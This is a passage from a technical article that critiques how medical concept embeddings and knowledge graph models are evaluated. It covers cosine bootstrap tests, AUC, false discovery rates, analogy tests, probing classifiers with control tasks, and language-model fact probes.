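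A crude rule that predicts a link whenever two members belong to the same group finds half of the nine million links, and its false-positive rate among all unlinked pairs is only 1.2 per cent. Yet it wrongly predicts a link for every unlinked pair within a group. The rate is low because few unlinked pairs fall within a group. An embedding that has learned only which branch of medicine a concept belongs to could do well on random pairs for the same reason.

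### Other thresholds

One can lower the number of false detections by raising the threshold, but then true pairs fail as well. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots the detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Beam and colleagues' result for cui2vec gives one point on such a curve, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.46. (Because their threshold depends on the semantic types, the score behind this curve is a pair's percentile among random pairs of its types, not its raw cosine.)

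The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the results across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen null pair. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and *Synthetic graphs for link prediction benchmarking* (2024) notes that random predictions give 0.5.

To see what a respectable AUC can conceal, suppose that the scores of true and unrelated pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that 46 per cent of true pairs pass at a tolerance of 5 per cent. The AUC is then 0.86. Among 100 true and 9,900 unrelated pairs, the expected results are:

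| False-positive tolerance | True pairs detected | Unrelated pairs detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 495 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 22 | 99 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |

No row would satisfy someone looking for causes. The lenient thresholds mostly yield false pairs and the strict ones miss nearly everything.

The AUC would still be 0.86 if there were 100 times as many unrelated pairs, because neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the ratio of true to false pairs. Sinha et al. list this as an advantage of the AUC, and it is one for comparing results from samples with different ratios. Mattos and colleagues consider the AUC unsuitable for evaluating link prediction because the unlinked majority dominates it. Their argument is better for a search among mostly unrelated pairs, because the people searching have to check each detection.

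The AUC also depends on which pairs serve as the null. In the invented set of diseases, causes could have a high AUC against random pairs and an AUC of 0.5 against siblings.

### Limiting false discoveries directly

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995, as Storey (2002) recounts, along with a procedure for keeping it below a chosen level q. The procedure needs a p-value for each of the m candidates, which is the probability that a null case would score at least as high. One sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

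p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

and then accepts the first k candidates. For 1,000 candidates and a q of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0001 for the second and 0.0005 for the tenth. The cosine bootstrap test uses 0.05 for every pair.

In an example from Storey and Tibshirani, researchers tested 6,215 yeast genes for links to places on the genome that might regulate them. At a p-value cut-off of 0.0085, 507 genes passed, but chance alone would produce about 53. At a cut-off of 0.00016, 205 passed and chance would produce only one. The stricter cut-off reduced the expected share of false discoveries from about 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but it also removed more than half of the detections.

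Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does not work for searching all of an embedding's pairs if the p-values come from comparing them with random pairs from the same embedding. Suppose there are N pairs of the right types, and someone compares each pair's cosine with the cosines of all N. The pair with the highest cosine then has a p-value of 1/N, and the kth highest has k/N. The procedure's limit for the kth pair is 0.05k/N, which is 20 times smaller, so it accepts no pairs, no matter how good the embedding is.

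A cutoff set from the scores of the pairs under test cannot control false discoveries. By definition, 1 per cent of the pairs score in the top 1 per cent, so the number of high scores never exceeds what the null predicts. Controlling false discoveries requires a null from another source, such as an embedding trained on shuffled data or a statistical model of how co-occurrence counts vary by chance.

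### P-values for health-record graphs

Xu, Gan and colleagues (2025) take the second route in *Inference of dependency knowledge graph for Electronic Health Records*, which builds knowledge graphs from patients' records. They start from a table of PMI values and compress it by singular value decomposition, much as Beam and colleagues did. They assume that the topic of a record drifts over time and determines which concepts are likely to appear. Under this assumption, they prove that, with enough data, the error in each entry of the compressed table approximately follows a normal distribution. They can then calculate how far an entry would stray from zero by chance, and so draw links with a controlled false-positive rate.

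The null hypothesis for a pair is in effect that its true entry is zero, meaning that the two concepts appear together as often as chance predicts. Beam and colleagues instead test whether a pair is closer than most other pairs. The difference matters in large datasets, where even faint associations are statistically significant. If chance predicts that 1,000 patients will have two particular conditions and 1,100 have both, the excess is only 10 per cent but more than three standard deviations.

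*ARCH* (2025) assigns p-values to the similarities between embeddings to test whether two concepts are related at all. It covers more than 60,000 concepts, drawn from billing-style codes and doctors' notes in the records of 12.5 million US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. For concepts from codes, the AUC was 0.926 for similar pairs and 0.810 for related pairs. For concepts from notes, the figures were 0.861 and 0.843.

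If the null hypothesis is that two diseases are not associated, linking emphysema and bladder cancer is a correct discovery, because smoking causes both. Someone looking for diseases that cause other diseases would call the same link a false discovery. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5 per cent therefore limits the share of reported links that are not real associations, but it doesn't limit the share that are not causal.

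Unlike most methods, *ARCH* uses a regression to remove indirect links. If smoking accounts for the association between the two diseases and the records capture smoking well, this step can in principle delete the link between them. But a direct link still wouldn't show which relation holds.

The embeddings detected side effects, a causal relation, with an AUC of 0.723, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.826. The improvement suggests that the vectors contained information about side effects that the original similarity scores didn't reflect.

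A more direct way to count false discoveries is to run the whole method on data that contain no real relations. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) does this for graphs built from patients' vital signs over time. In VitalDB, one of its two datasets, a real graph contained about 28 relations on average. The same method found only 0.20 or 0.37 per cent as many in the null data, depending on how the researchers constructed the null. These graphs don't use embedding similarity. The equivalent for embeddings is retraining on shuffled data, but that count would also cover only relations that arise by chance, because shuffling destroys sibling relations and shared causes too.

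### Why a fixed tolerance is still useful

Beam and colleagues' choice of a common false-positive tolerance is easy to defend for comparing two embeddings on the same pairs. It lets the cut-off adjust to each embedding's range of cosines, unlike a common cut-off such as 0.5, and the result is easy to read.

With a fixed tolerance, researchers also need only a list of true pairs to estimate the detection rate. Estimating precision requires knowing how many of the 5.88 billion pairs are causal, which nobody can determine at present, or at least having a sample of pairs that experts have checked, since the databases have gaps.

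The formula for precision supports this defence. If two embeddings have the same tolerance, the one with the higher detection rate also has the higher precision, whatever the share of true pairs among the candidates. In one of Beam and colleagues' comparisons, cui2vec detected 0.48 of the causal pairs and an older embedding detected 0.29. If one candidate in 100 were truly causal, their precision would be only 8.8 and 5.5 per cent respectively.

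This holds only at the tolerance tested, because ROC curves can cross. One embedding might detect more pairs than another at 5 per cent and fewer at 0.1 per cent. Mattos and colleagues found that a strict test can change how methods appear to rank. They compared simple formulas that need no training with five neural networks that had looked strong in tests with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. On Cora, a set of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, they counted how many hidden links scored above the 1,000th-highest unlinked pair, a tolerance of about 0.03 per cent. The best neural network found 7.0 per cent of the hidden links, while a formula based on random walks found 11.2 per cent.

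Beam and colleagues could have checked for such reversals by also reporting detection rates at false-positive tolerances of 1 and 0.1 per cent. Drawing more random pairs would help set the stricter threshold accurately. With 10,000 pairs, only 10 lie above the 99.9th percentile, so the actual false-positive rate there could easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

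## A medical test that passes one causal relation and fails another

Beam and colleagues reported a single detection rate for three causal relations combined. In 2020, Chang and colleagues reported separate rates for two of them. In some models, almost every pair in one relation passed the cosine bootstrap test, while almost no pair in the other did.

### Five models of one graph

Chang and colleagues built their graph from a 2019 release of the UMLS. They kept the SNOMED CT concepts in eight semantic groups, including disorders, procedures, and chemicals and drugs. They left out "living beings", the group that contains bacteria and viruses, so the graph lacks pairs such as influenza virus and influenza. A typical "causative agent" in the graph is instead a substance, such as a drug that causes an allergy.

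The UMLS lists links in both directions. If a fact were in the training data and its reverse in the test data, a model could answer by reversing the training fact. Chang and colleagues prevented this by putting both versions of each fact in the same set. They used 1,965,032 facts for training, 48,936 for tuning and 49,788 for testing.

They trained TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE. SimplE is related to DistMult but gives each concept two vectors, one for when it is the head of a fact and one for when it is the tail. The vectors had 512 dimensions, and training contrasted each true fact with 60 false ones.

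ComplEx did best in the usual ranking test, which hides the head or tail of each test fact. It ranked the correct concept first in 36.0 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 65.2 per cent. RotatE ranked it first least often, in 16.2 per cent of cases.

For comparison, they used two existing sets of embeddings, cui2vec and Snomed2Vec. Agarwal and colleagues made Snomed2Vec from SNOMED CT's graph, partly by following random walks from concept to concept and treating each walk like a sentence. Chang and colleagues point out that this kind of training uses the connections between concepts but discards the names of the relations.

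### Nearly everything or nearly nothing

Chang and colleagues applied the cosine bootstrap test to all seven sets of embeddings, following the published recipe. These are the detection rates:

| Model | "Cause of" | "Causative agent of" |
|---|---|---|
| Snomed2Vec | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| cui2vec | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| TransE | 0.978 | 0.765 |
| RotatE | 0.943 | 0.242 |
| DistMult | 0.971 | 0.014 |
| SimplE | 0.791 | 0.011 |
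| ComplEx | 0.921 | 0.001 |

Random vectors would score about 0.05 in either column. Three of the models did worse than that on "causative agent of", although they detected most of the "cause of" pairs.

The two rates for cui2vec are nearly equal, so there is probably no large gap between these relations behind the combined figure of 0.46 that Beam and colleagues published. ComplEx's rates are 0.921 and 0.001, yet with equal numbers of pairs in the two relations, its combined rate would be 0.461. Anyone who saw only the combined rates would conclude that ComplEx and cui2vec captured causes equally well.

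Chang and colleagues also gave the five knowledge graph models the head and tail of each test fact and had them rank the 170 relation types. (Cui2vec and Snomed2Vec have no parameters for relations, so they can't do this task.) For ComplEx and RotatE, the article gives separate results for the two causal relations:

| | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|
| "Cause of": pairs that pass the cosine test | 92.1% | 94.3% |
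| "Cause of": facts with the right relation ranked first | 66.2% | 73.8% |
| "Causative agent of": pairs that pass the cosine test | 0.1% | 24.2% |
| "Causative agent of": facts with the right relation ranked first | 82.2% | 99.3% |

By cosine similarity, both models capture "cause of" far better than "causative agent of", but they correctly identify "causative agent of" more often. ComplEx identified the relation in 96 of the 145 "cause of" facts in the test set (66 per cent) and 249 of the 303 "causative agent of" facts (82 per cent). A random guess among 170 relations would be right 0.6 per cent of the time. If the facts are independent, the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it's unlikely to be due to chance.

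These successes don't prove that ComplEx encodes which chemical causes which disorder. If few other relations join chemicals to disorders, a model could identify "causative agent of" from the two terms' groups alone. Even then, the model would encode which groups the relation joins, and a detection rate of 0.001 gives no indication of that.

### Does the distance between groups explain the gap?

Chang and colleagues found that "cause of" mostly joins concepts within one semantic group, such as two disorders, while "causative agent of" joins concepts from different groups, such as a chemical and a disorder. This fits SNOMED CT's rules for recording causes. Knowledge graph embeddings tend to form clusters by group, so causal pairs within a group start out closer together than causal pairs across groups. Chang and colleagues argue that using cosine similarity assumes all related concepts are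 close, whatever the relation.

They are right about the assumption, but the distance between groups can't by itself produce these numbers, because matching the null pairs by type should already correct for it. If chemicals are far from disorders, random pairs of a chemical and a disorder also have low cosines, which lowers the threshold.

The results across models also don't fit well with the explanation that separation between semantic groups caused the failures. TransE and RotatE separated the groups most clearly, yet they had the highest detection rates for "causative agent of" among the five models. In Chang and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, these two models produced clearly separate clusters, while ComplEx, DistMult and SimplE produced rounder ones grouped about the origin. A linear classifier also identified a concept's semantic group more reliably from TransE and RotatE vectors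 (99.3 and 99.5 per cent) than from the other three (95.3 to 97.1 per cent).

### Why fewer than 5 per cent?

Chance can't explain ComplEx's low detection rate of 0.001. The article doesn't give the number of pairs, but if ComplEx detected at least one, there must have been at least 667, because one pair out of fewer would round to 0.002 or more. Random vectors would detect about 33 of 667 pairs.

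Two explanations seem plausible, though both are inferences from the published numbers.

As described earlier, *R/benchmarks.R* in Beam and colleagues' software adds every listed cause to the pool of effects. This puts same-type pairs in the null distribution, which raises the threshold mainly for relations that join different types. For "causative agent of", some of the null pairs would join two chemicals, while the causes in "cause of" are mostly disorders anyway. The error would therefore lower the detection rate for "causative agent of" much more than for "cause of", which matches the reported results.

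It's unclear whether Chang and colleagues used this software. Their description of the null pairs matches the intended procedure, but they don't say what code drew them. They report a separate rate for each causal relation, as the software does, which hints that they used it. Confirming this would require checking the code they ran.

Even if they did use it, the extra pairs probably don't fully explain ComplEx's low detection rate. In Chang and colleagues' semantic-type benchmark, only 24.9 per cent of ComplEx's same-type pairs had a cosine above the 95th percentile of mixed-type pairs, so same-type pairs aren't dramatically closer than the others. If both kinds of pair have normally distributed cosines with the same spread, 3.4 per cent of unrelated mixed-type pairs would still pass when a tenth of the null draws were same-type pairs, and 1 per cent would when half were. ComplEx detected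 true pairs at only a tenth of the lower rate.

Same-type pairs would also lower scores more in TransE and RotatE, where 57.9 and 54.4 per cent of them were above the 95th percentile, yet both models scored higher than ComplEx on "causative agent of". This comparison isn't conclusive, because the percentages are averages over many types, and chemicals may be much more tightly clustered than the average type.

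A model can learn a relation in a way that puts true pairs further apart than random ones. During training, DistMult has to learn weights that give false facts low scores. Developers usually make false facts by replacing one concept in a true fact with a random one, so some have a second chemical in place of the disorder. Chemicals' embeddings have similar values in certain entries. The model can give these chemical-chemical pairs low scores by learning negative weights for those entries, but then a disorder scores highest when its values there are opposite in sign to the chemical's.

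For example, take the chemical (1, 1) and a relation with the weights (−1, 1):

| Candidate | Vector | DistMult score | Cosine with the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disorder it causes | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| An unrelated disorder | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Another chemical | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The scores rank the candidates correctly, and the cosines reverse that order. If many disorders followed the pattern in the first two rows, few true pairs would reach the top 5 per cent.

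For "cause of", the same pressure has the opposite effect. Some of the false facts have a chemical in place of the second disorder, and the model can avoid them by giving positive weights to the entries in which disorders are alike. This brings causally linked disorders closer together.

In TransE, the disorder that a chemical h causes should be near h + r. Adding the same r to every chemical preserves the differences between them, so on average a chemical is closer to its own disorder than to the disorders of other chemicals. That would explain why TransE still detected 76.5 per cent of the pairs. Yang and colleagues had already identified the essential difference between DistMult and TransE, which have the same number of parameters, as DistMult's use of multiplication where TransE uses addition. This choice can affect the whole layout of an embedding. Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018),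 in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found sharp differences between the geometries that different classes of these models produce.

Detection rates below 5 per cent also occur in a version of the test that doesn't mix chemicals with disorders. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings detect comorbid conditions, using eight conditions and the records of about 500,000 patients in the UK Biobank. For each of the eight, it compared the cosines between the condition and its known comorbidities with the cosines between the condition and random ones. All the concepts were conditions, so a listed cause of another type couldn't enter the null distribution.

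One of their embeddings came from ClinBERT, a language model trained on health records, which turned the description of each condition into a vector. In a second version they added the names of the broader categories to which the condition belongs. The table shows the detection rates for three of the eight conditions:

| | Kidney transplant rejection | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
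| ClinBERT | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| ClinBERT with category names | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The category names did raise the correlation between the embedding's cosines and a measure of how close two conditions are in the medical hierarchy, from 0.40 to 0.51. The detection rates probably fell because pairs from the same category now filled the top 5 per cent of random pairs, and comorbid conditions often belong to different categories. Diabetes, for instance, damages the eyes and the kidneys.

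This supports the second explanation, since scores were near zero even with a null distribution of the right kind of concept. But the evidence is limited. A zero means little for a short list, because random vectors would detect none of 20 conditions about 36 per cent of the time. Adding category names also had mixed effects on another model, BioGPT, including a rise in its detection rate for prematurity from 0.14 to 0.57.

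Two checks on Chang and colleagues' vectors would help to separate the explanations. One could redraw the null pairs, excluding the listed causes. If the detection rate for "causative agent of" then rose well above 5 per cent, the listed causes had been lowering it. One could also count how many true pairs fall below the 5th percentile of the new null distribution. If true pairs are unusually far apart, many more than 5 per cent of them should fall there, and a test of only the upper end would have missed a strong association.

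### Is the test fair to these models?

A defender of the cosine bootstrap test could object that these models weren't trained to place related concepts close together. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) notes that most knowledge graph embeddings measure closeness only after a relation-specific transformation. Comparing the untransformed vectors therefore skips a step the models were trained to use. On this view, the low scores result from misusing the test and don't count against using it on embeddings like cui2vec, where training does bring associated concepts together.

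The objection is right that ComplEx's score of 0.001 is no reason to think it a bad model of SNOMED CT. But Beam and colleagues offered their method as "of general use for future medical embedding work", without restricting it to embeddings trained on co-occurrence. If that restriction is necessary, readers need to know how a model was trained to interpret its score, and a ranking that mixes these embeddings with others is misleading. The study provides less evidence against using the test to compare cui2vec with similar embeddings, because cui2vec is the only one of the study's seven models trained on medical texts or patients' records.

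ComplEx and RotatE also pose a technical problem, because computing a cosine requires flattening their complex vectors into real numbers. If the real and imaginary parts are listed separately, the dot product of two flattened vectors equals the ComplEx score for a relation whose entries are all 1, which applies no rotation. Another way of handling the complex entries might have produced higher detection rates for these two models.

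Flattening can't be the main cause, though. DistMult has only real entries and one vector per concept, and it detected just 1.4 per cent of the "causative agent of" pairs. (SimplE is a less clear case. Its entries are real too, but it has two vectors per concept, so the result may depend on which ones are compared.)

The most serious doubt concerns the high scores, because the pairs in the cosine test may have been in the training data. The test set had only 303 "causative agent of" facts, but the detection rate of 0.001 implies that the cosine test used at least 667 pairs, so more than half of them must have come from elsewhere. Chang and colleagues may have used Beam and colleagues' list, but that list comes from the same UMLS table as the graph. Since about 95 per cent of the graph's facts were training facts, most of the tested pairs probably were too.

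Comparing TransE's 0.978 on "cause of" with cui2vec's 0.559 is unfair because TransE's training data probably included most of the answers, whereas cui2vec was trained on articles, clinical notes and insurance claims. Snomed2Vec has the same advantage as TransE, since its random walks follow links in SNOMED CT. Some of the gap between these two models and cui2vec may therefore reflect memorised links.

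However, ComplEx had probably trained on most of the "causative agent of" pairs, which makes it more striking that almost none of them had an unusually high cosine. Memorisation also cannot fully explain ComplEx's success at identifying the relation, because the facts used in that task came from the test set, and Chang and colleagues had kept the reversed versions of those facts out of the training data.

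### Low scores with relational information, high scores without it

ComplEx's results for "causative agent of" clearly show that a model can have information about a relation and still have a low detection rate. This holds whichever explanation of the below-chance scores is right. If the null distribution was faulty, the low score came from the test. If the true pairs are unusually far apart, the model has separated them from random pairs, but the test counts only pairs that are unusually close.

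Snomed2Vec, by contrast, had the highest detection rate of all seven models on "causative agent of", 0.903, although its training discarded the names of the relations. A random walk from a drug to an allergy it causes makes the two concepts neighbours, but any other kind of link between them would have done the same. Its vectors might still contain clues to the relation, such as the types of the two concepts, but one would expect a high score even if they encoded only that the concepts are linked.

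DistMult detected 97.1 per cent of the "cause of" pairs, more than any other model except TransE. Most of these pairs consist of two disorders, so their semantic groups don't show which one is the cause. DistMult's score can't show this either, because it is the same in both directions, yet the cosine test counts nearly all of these pairs as successes.

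## Tests that name the relation

### Ranking the relations for a pair

Chang and colleagues recommend replacing the cosine test with relation prediction, in which a model ranks the 170 relations for a given pair. The mean reciprocal rank, a common summary of the results, is the average of 1 divided by the correct relation's rank. If the correct relation ranks first, second and fourth in three tests, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58.

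The last column of the table gives results for the more usual task of finding a missing concept.

| Model | Correct relation first | Correct relation in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct concept first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplE | 80.3% | 94.6% | 0.854 | 33.7% |
| RotatE | 79.9% | 95.7% | 0.849 | 16.2% |
| TransE | 72.7% | 96.5% | 0.800 | 21.2% |
| ComplEx | 60.6% | 91.4% | 0.731 | 36.0% |
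| DistMult | 56.9% | 94.6% | 0.734 | 30.9% |

ComplEx was best at finding concepts but fourth at naming relations, while RotatE was last at finding concepts and a close second at naming relations. This may be because the false facts used in training usually contain a wrong concept rather than a wrong relation. Such training teaches a model to rank concepts for a given relation, but doesn't ensure that its scores for different relations are comparable.

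DistMult gives a relation the same score in both directions, so it ranks the relations for (A, B) exactly as it ranks them for (B, A). If A causes B, the correct answer is "cause of" for one order and the inverse relation for the other. DistMult can't rank both first, so it can be right about at most half of such facts. This limit doesn't apply to relations that hold both ways, such as "same as", which may be how DistMult got above 50 per cent overall.

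Relation prediction can also be too easy, when the types of the two concepts give the answer away. Chang and colleagues sorted the relations by the semantic groups they join, which gives some idea of how much this matters:

| Groups that the relation joins | Test facts | RotatE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups, each to itself | 29,028 | 0.784 | 0.605 |
| One group to itself | 72 | 0.972 | 0.600 |
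| Several groups to several, mixed | 15,044 | 0.973 | 0.867 |
| Several groups to one | 2,509 | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| One group to several | 2,497 | 0.975 | 0.738 |
| One group to a different one | 420 | 0.985 | 0.889 |

(The figures are mean reciprocal ranks. RotatE's 0.972 or its companion figure must contain a slip, because the article says that the correct relation came first for 97.6 per cent of those 72 facts, and a mean reciprocal rank can't be lower than that share.)

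RotatE scored at least 0.97 in five of the six categories and 0.784 in the largest. In that category, many different relations join disorders to disorders or procedures to procedures, so the types narrow the choice much less. This suggests that types account for a good part of the high scores elsewhere. Chang and colleagues explain the lower score by the category's vague and nearly synonymous relations, such as "same as" and "possibly equivalent to". Both explanations are plausible, but neither fits ComplEx very well, since it also scored poorly on relations that join several groups to one.

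A type-only baseline, which predicts the most common relation in the training data for each combination of types, would help to separate them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test facts linking a chemical to a disorder use "causative agent of". The baseline would get 90 per cent of them right without any embedding, so if a model got 99 per cent, only the extra 9 percentage points could be credited to its embedding. Chang and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

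The test also includes only related pairs, so a model never has to reject a pair. It could rank "may treat" first for both abciximab with myocardial ischemia and metronidazole with myocardial ischemia without losing a point.

### Offsets and analogies

Cui2vec can't do relation prediction, but an analogy can supply the relation by example. To find what "measles virus" causes, given that "influenza virus" causes "influenza", one computes

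influenza − influenza virus + measles virus

and picks the term whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If the embedding represents causation as a constant offset, as TransE does, the answer should be "measles".

However, "measles" is probably the closest term to "measles virus" anyway. For vectors of length 1, the score of a candidate x is proportional to

cos(x, influenza) − cos(x, influenza virus) + cos(x, measles virus)

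When the two example terms are close together, the first two cosines nearly cancel, and the ranking depends mainly on closeness to "measles virus".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured this effect on a standard collection of analogies in 14 categories, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. One baseline ignored the example and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word. Another added the second and third words without subtracting the first. The table shows the overall accuracy of each method in three skip-gram embeddings that differed in their context windows:

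| Window on each side | Full offset | Second word plus third | Neighbour of third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The offset carries information, since using it improved accuracy in every category. But the embedding with the lowest accuracy, 0.53, gave the best evidence of consistent offsets, because the baselines accounted for so little of its score. For plurals, with the five-word window, choosing the nearest neighbour without using the offset gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Even reversing the offset gave the right answer 45 per cent of the time.

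Researchers normally exclude the three given words from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the method returned the third word in 93 per cent of cases, which in the medical example would mean returning "measles virus".

A consistent offset should also work backwards. When Linzen reversed the analogies, accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, which can be explained by the fact that a state has many cities. But countries and their capitals match one to one, and accuracy for the best-known capitals still fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

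Medical analogies are harder. In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) built a test set, BMASS, from the UMLS. They chose 25 relations, drew 50 pairs for each, and combined every pair with the other 49 to make 61,250 analogies. Average accuracy was only 10 to 12 per cent for five embeddings trained on medical abstracts. This is far above chance, since there were about 230,000 or more candidate phrases. Accuracy exceeded 50 per cent for some relations, including the one between a drug and its salt form, but stayed below 5 per cent for others, including the one between a body part and the larger structure it belongs to.

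Two of the 25 relations are causal. For "has causative agent", which links a condition to its cause, the correct answer often ranked fairly high even when it wasn't first. From cause to condition, wrong guesses tended to be further from a correct answer. One likely reason is that an agent can cause several conditions. Questions in this direction had 4.6 correct answers on average, compared with 2.0 in the other. Adding the same offset to an agent's vector always gives the same point, so the method can find all of the agent's conditions only if their vectors lie close together.

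Newman-Griffis and colleagues identify three further assumptions in the method. One is that an analogy has a single answer, but influenza causes both cough and fever. Another is that the example illustrates only the intended relation, but "brother" and "sister" are siblings as well as male and female counterparts, whereas "husband" and "wife" are not siblings. The third is that the relation is specific enough for an example to be informative. They found that accepting several answers and averaging over several examples raised accuracy for some relations and lowered it for others.

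Many wrong answers were near neighbours, as expected from Linzen's results. For example, one embedding returned "embryonic endoderm" when the test called for a term related to "endoderm", an embryonic tissue. The embeddings also represented most phrases by averaging the vectors of their words, which can lose information about the phrase as a whole. A low score on BMASS therefore shows only that this method failed to retrieve a relation, which the embedding may still encode.

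### Classifiers trained on pairs

A relation may be more complicated than a constant offset, but one can still try to write a formula for it. For categories, a formula might assume that "animal" occurs in most of the contexts where "dog" does, but not the reverse. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compared many such formulas and found that none worked best across all four datasets. On the BLESS dataset, the best formula did fairly well among its 100 top-ranked pairs, with an average precision of 0.54. Over the whole ranking, its average precision was 0.051, about what a random order would achieve, since 5 per cent of the pairs have the relation.

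Researchers can train a classifier to detect a relation by giving it the two vectors of each pair, often joined end to end, and a label for whether the relation holds. They then test it on new pairs. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues showed that such classifiers tend to learn about single words rather than pairs, a problem they called lexical memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives an example. If the training pairs (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) are all labelled true, a classifier may accept any pair that ends in "animal". *HyperLex* (2016) found trained models that accepted even (plant, animal). A medical classifier could likewise learn that "rash" is often an effect and accept every proposed cause of a rash.

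The usual remedy is a lexical split, which keeps any word that appeared in training out of the test set. This can have a large effect on the results. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on BERT's vectors to decide whether one word names a category that includes the other. They used hard negatives, pairs that lack the tested relation but resemble the true pairs in other respects. Here the wrong category always belonged to the same broad class as the right one, such as animals or plants.

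The classifier scored 92.8 per cent when the test used familiar categories with new members, but only 58.5 per cent when the categories were new too, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A classifier given only the category's vector did no better than guessing, so the full classifier couldn't have scored well by memorising which categories were usually correct. It had probably learned which words belong to each familiar category, which didn't help with new ones. A classifier trained on causes could similarly learn what tends to cause a rash without learning anything about causation in general.

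Even a lexical split doesn't rule out every shortcut. "Dermatitis" may be absent from the training set, but its vector is probably close to that of "rash".

#### Controls for what the classifier learns

Random labels can also show how easily a classifier memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

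| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one could have achieved most of its score by memorising. To check for lexical memorisation in causal pairs, one could choose a label for each effect by coin flip and give that label to every pair containing the effect. A classifier that learned these labels well could also memorise effects in the real task.

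*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method, arguing that random tags make the control task unlike language and rather trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters could solve most of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two.

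Some recent studies use controls that target a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can distinguish a language model's successful internal states from its failed ones. Success rates varied with a state's position, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. With causal pairs, one could similarly shuffle the labels among pairs with the same two semantic types.

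Names can also reveal the answer, since "influenza virus" and "influenza" share most of their letters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a control classifier on short sequences of letters from the text instead of the model's vectors, and a similar control would be easy to build from the names of medical concepts. *Excess Separability* (2026) goes further and requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone. It also warns that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the model.

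#### The choice of wrong pairs

A test's difficulty depends greatly on its negative examples. In *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022) trained classifiers to decide whether two word pairs, such as Paris/France and Rome/Italy, have the same relation. They made the negative examples in three ways. The table shows accuracy on ten factual relations for RoBERTa-large, a language model, and fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

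| Wrong pair | Example | RoBERTa-large | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member replaced by another of its type | Paris, Japan | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Order reversed | France, Paris | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Two members of the same type | Paris, Rome | 94.4% | 95.9% |

Both methods almost always recognised a reversed pair, but for Paris and France this required only telling a city from a country, not identifying the capital. Keeping the types intact made the task much harder. Some of the errors on that version were wrongly counted, because four of the relations allow several correct partners and a random replacement could be one of them. Without those four relations, RoBERTa-large still reached only 68.5 per cent.

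### Questions for language models

A language model can receive the relation in words, so it needs no extra classifier. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, test factual knowledge by turning each possible answer into a complete statement:

- The capital of Uganda is Thimphu.
- The capital of Uganda is Kampala.
- The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires.

BEAR contains 7,731 items covering 60 relations. For each item, the model assigns a probability to every statement, and it passes if the correct one is the most probable. The best of the 22 models tested, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, got 66.9 per cent right, compared with 4.7 per cent for random guessing.

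The answer options for each question are all of the same type, and each option is correct equally often across the questions for a relation. A model therefore can't pick out the correct answer by its type or its frequency, as it could in an older probe, LAMA. In LAMA, the correct answer to 72 per cent of the questions about continents was "Antarctica", because the data included so many small Antarctic islands. Wiland and colleagues also removed questions that contained their own answer, such as which company makes the Apple Watch.

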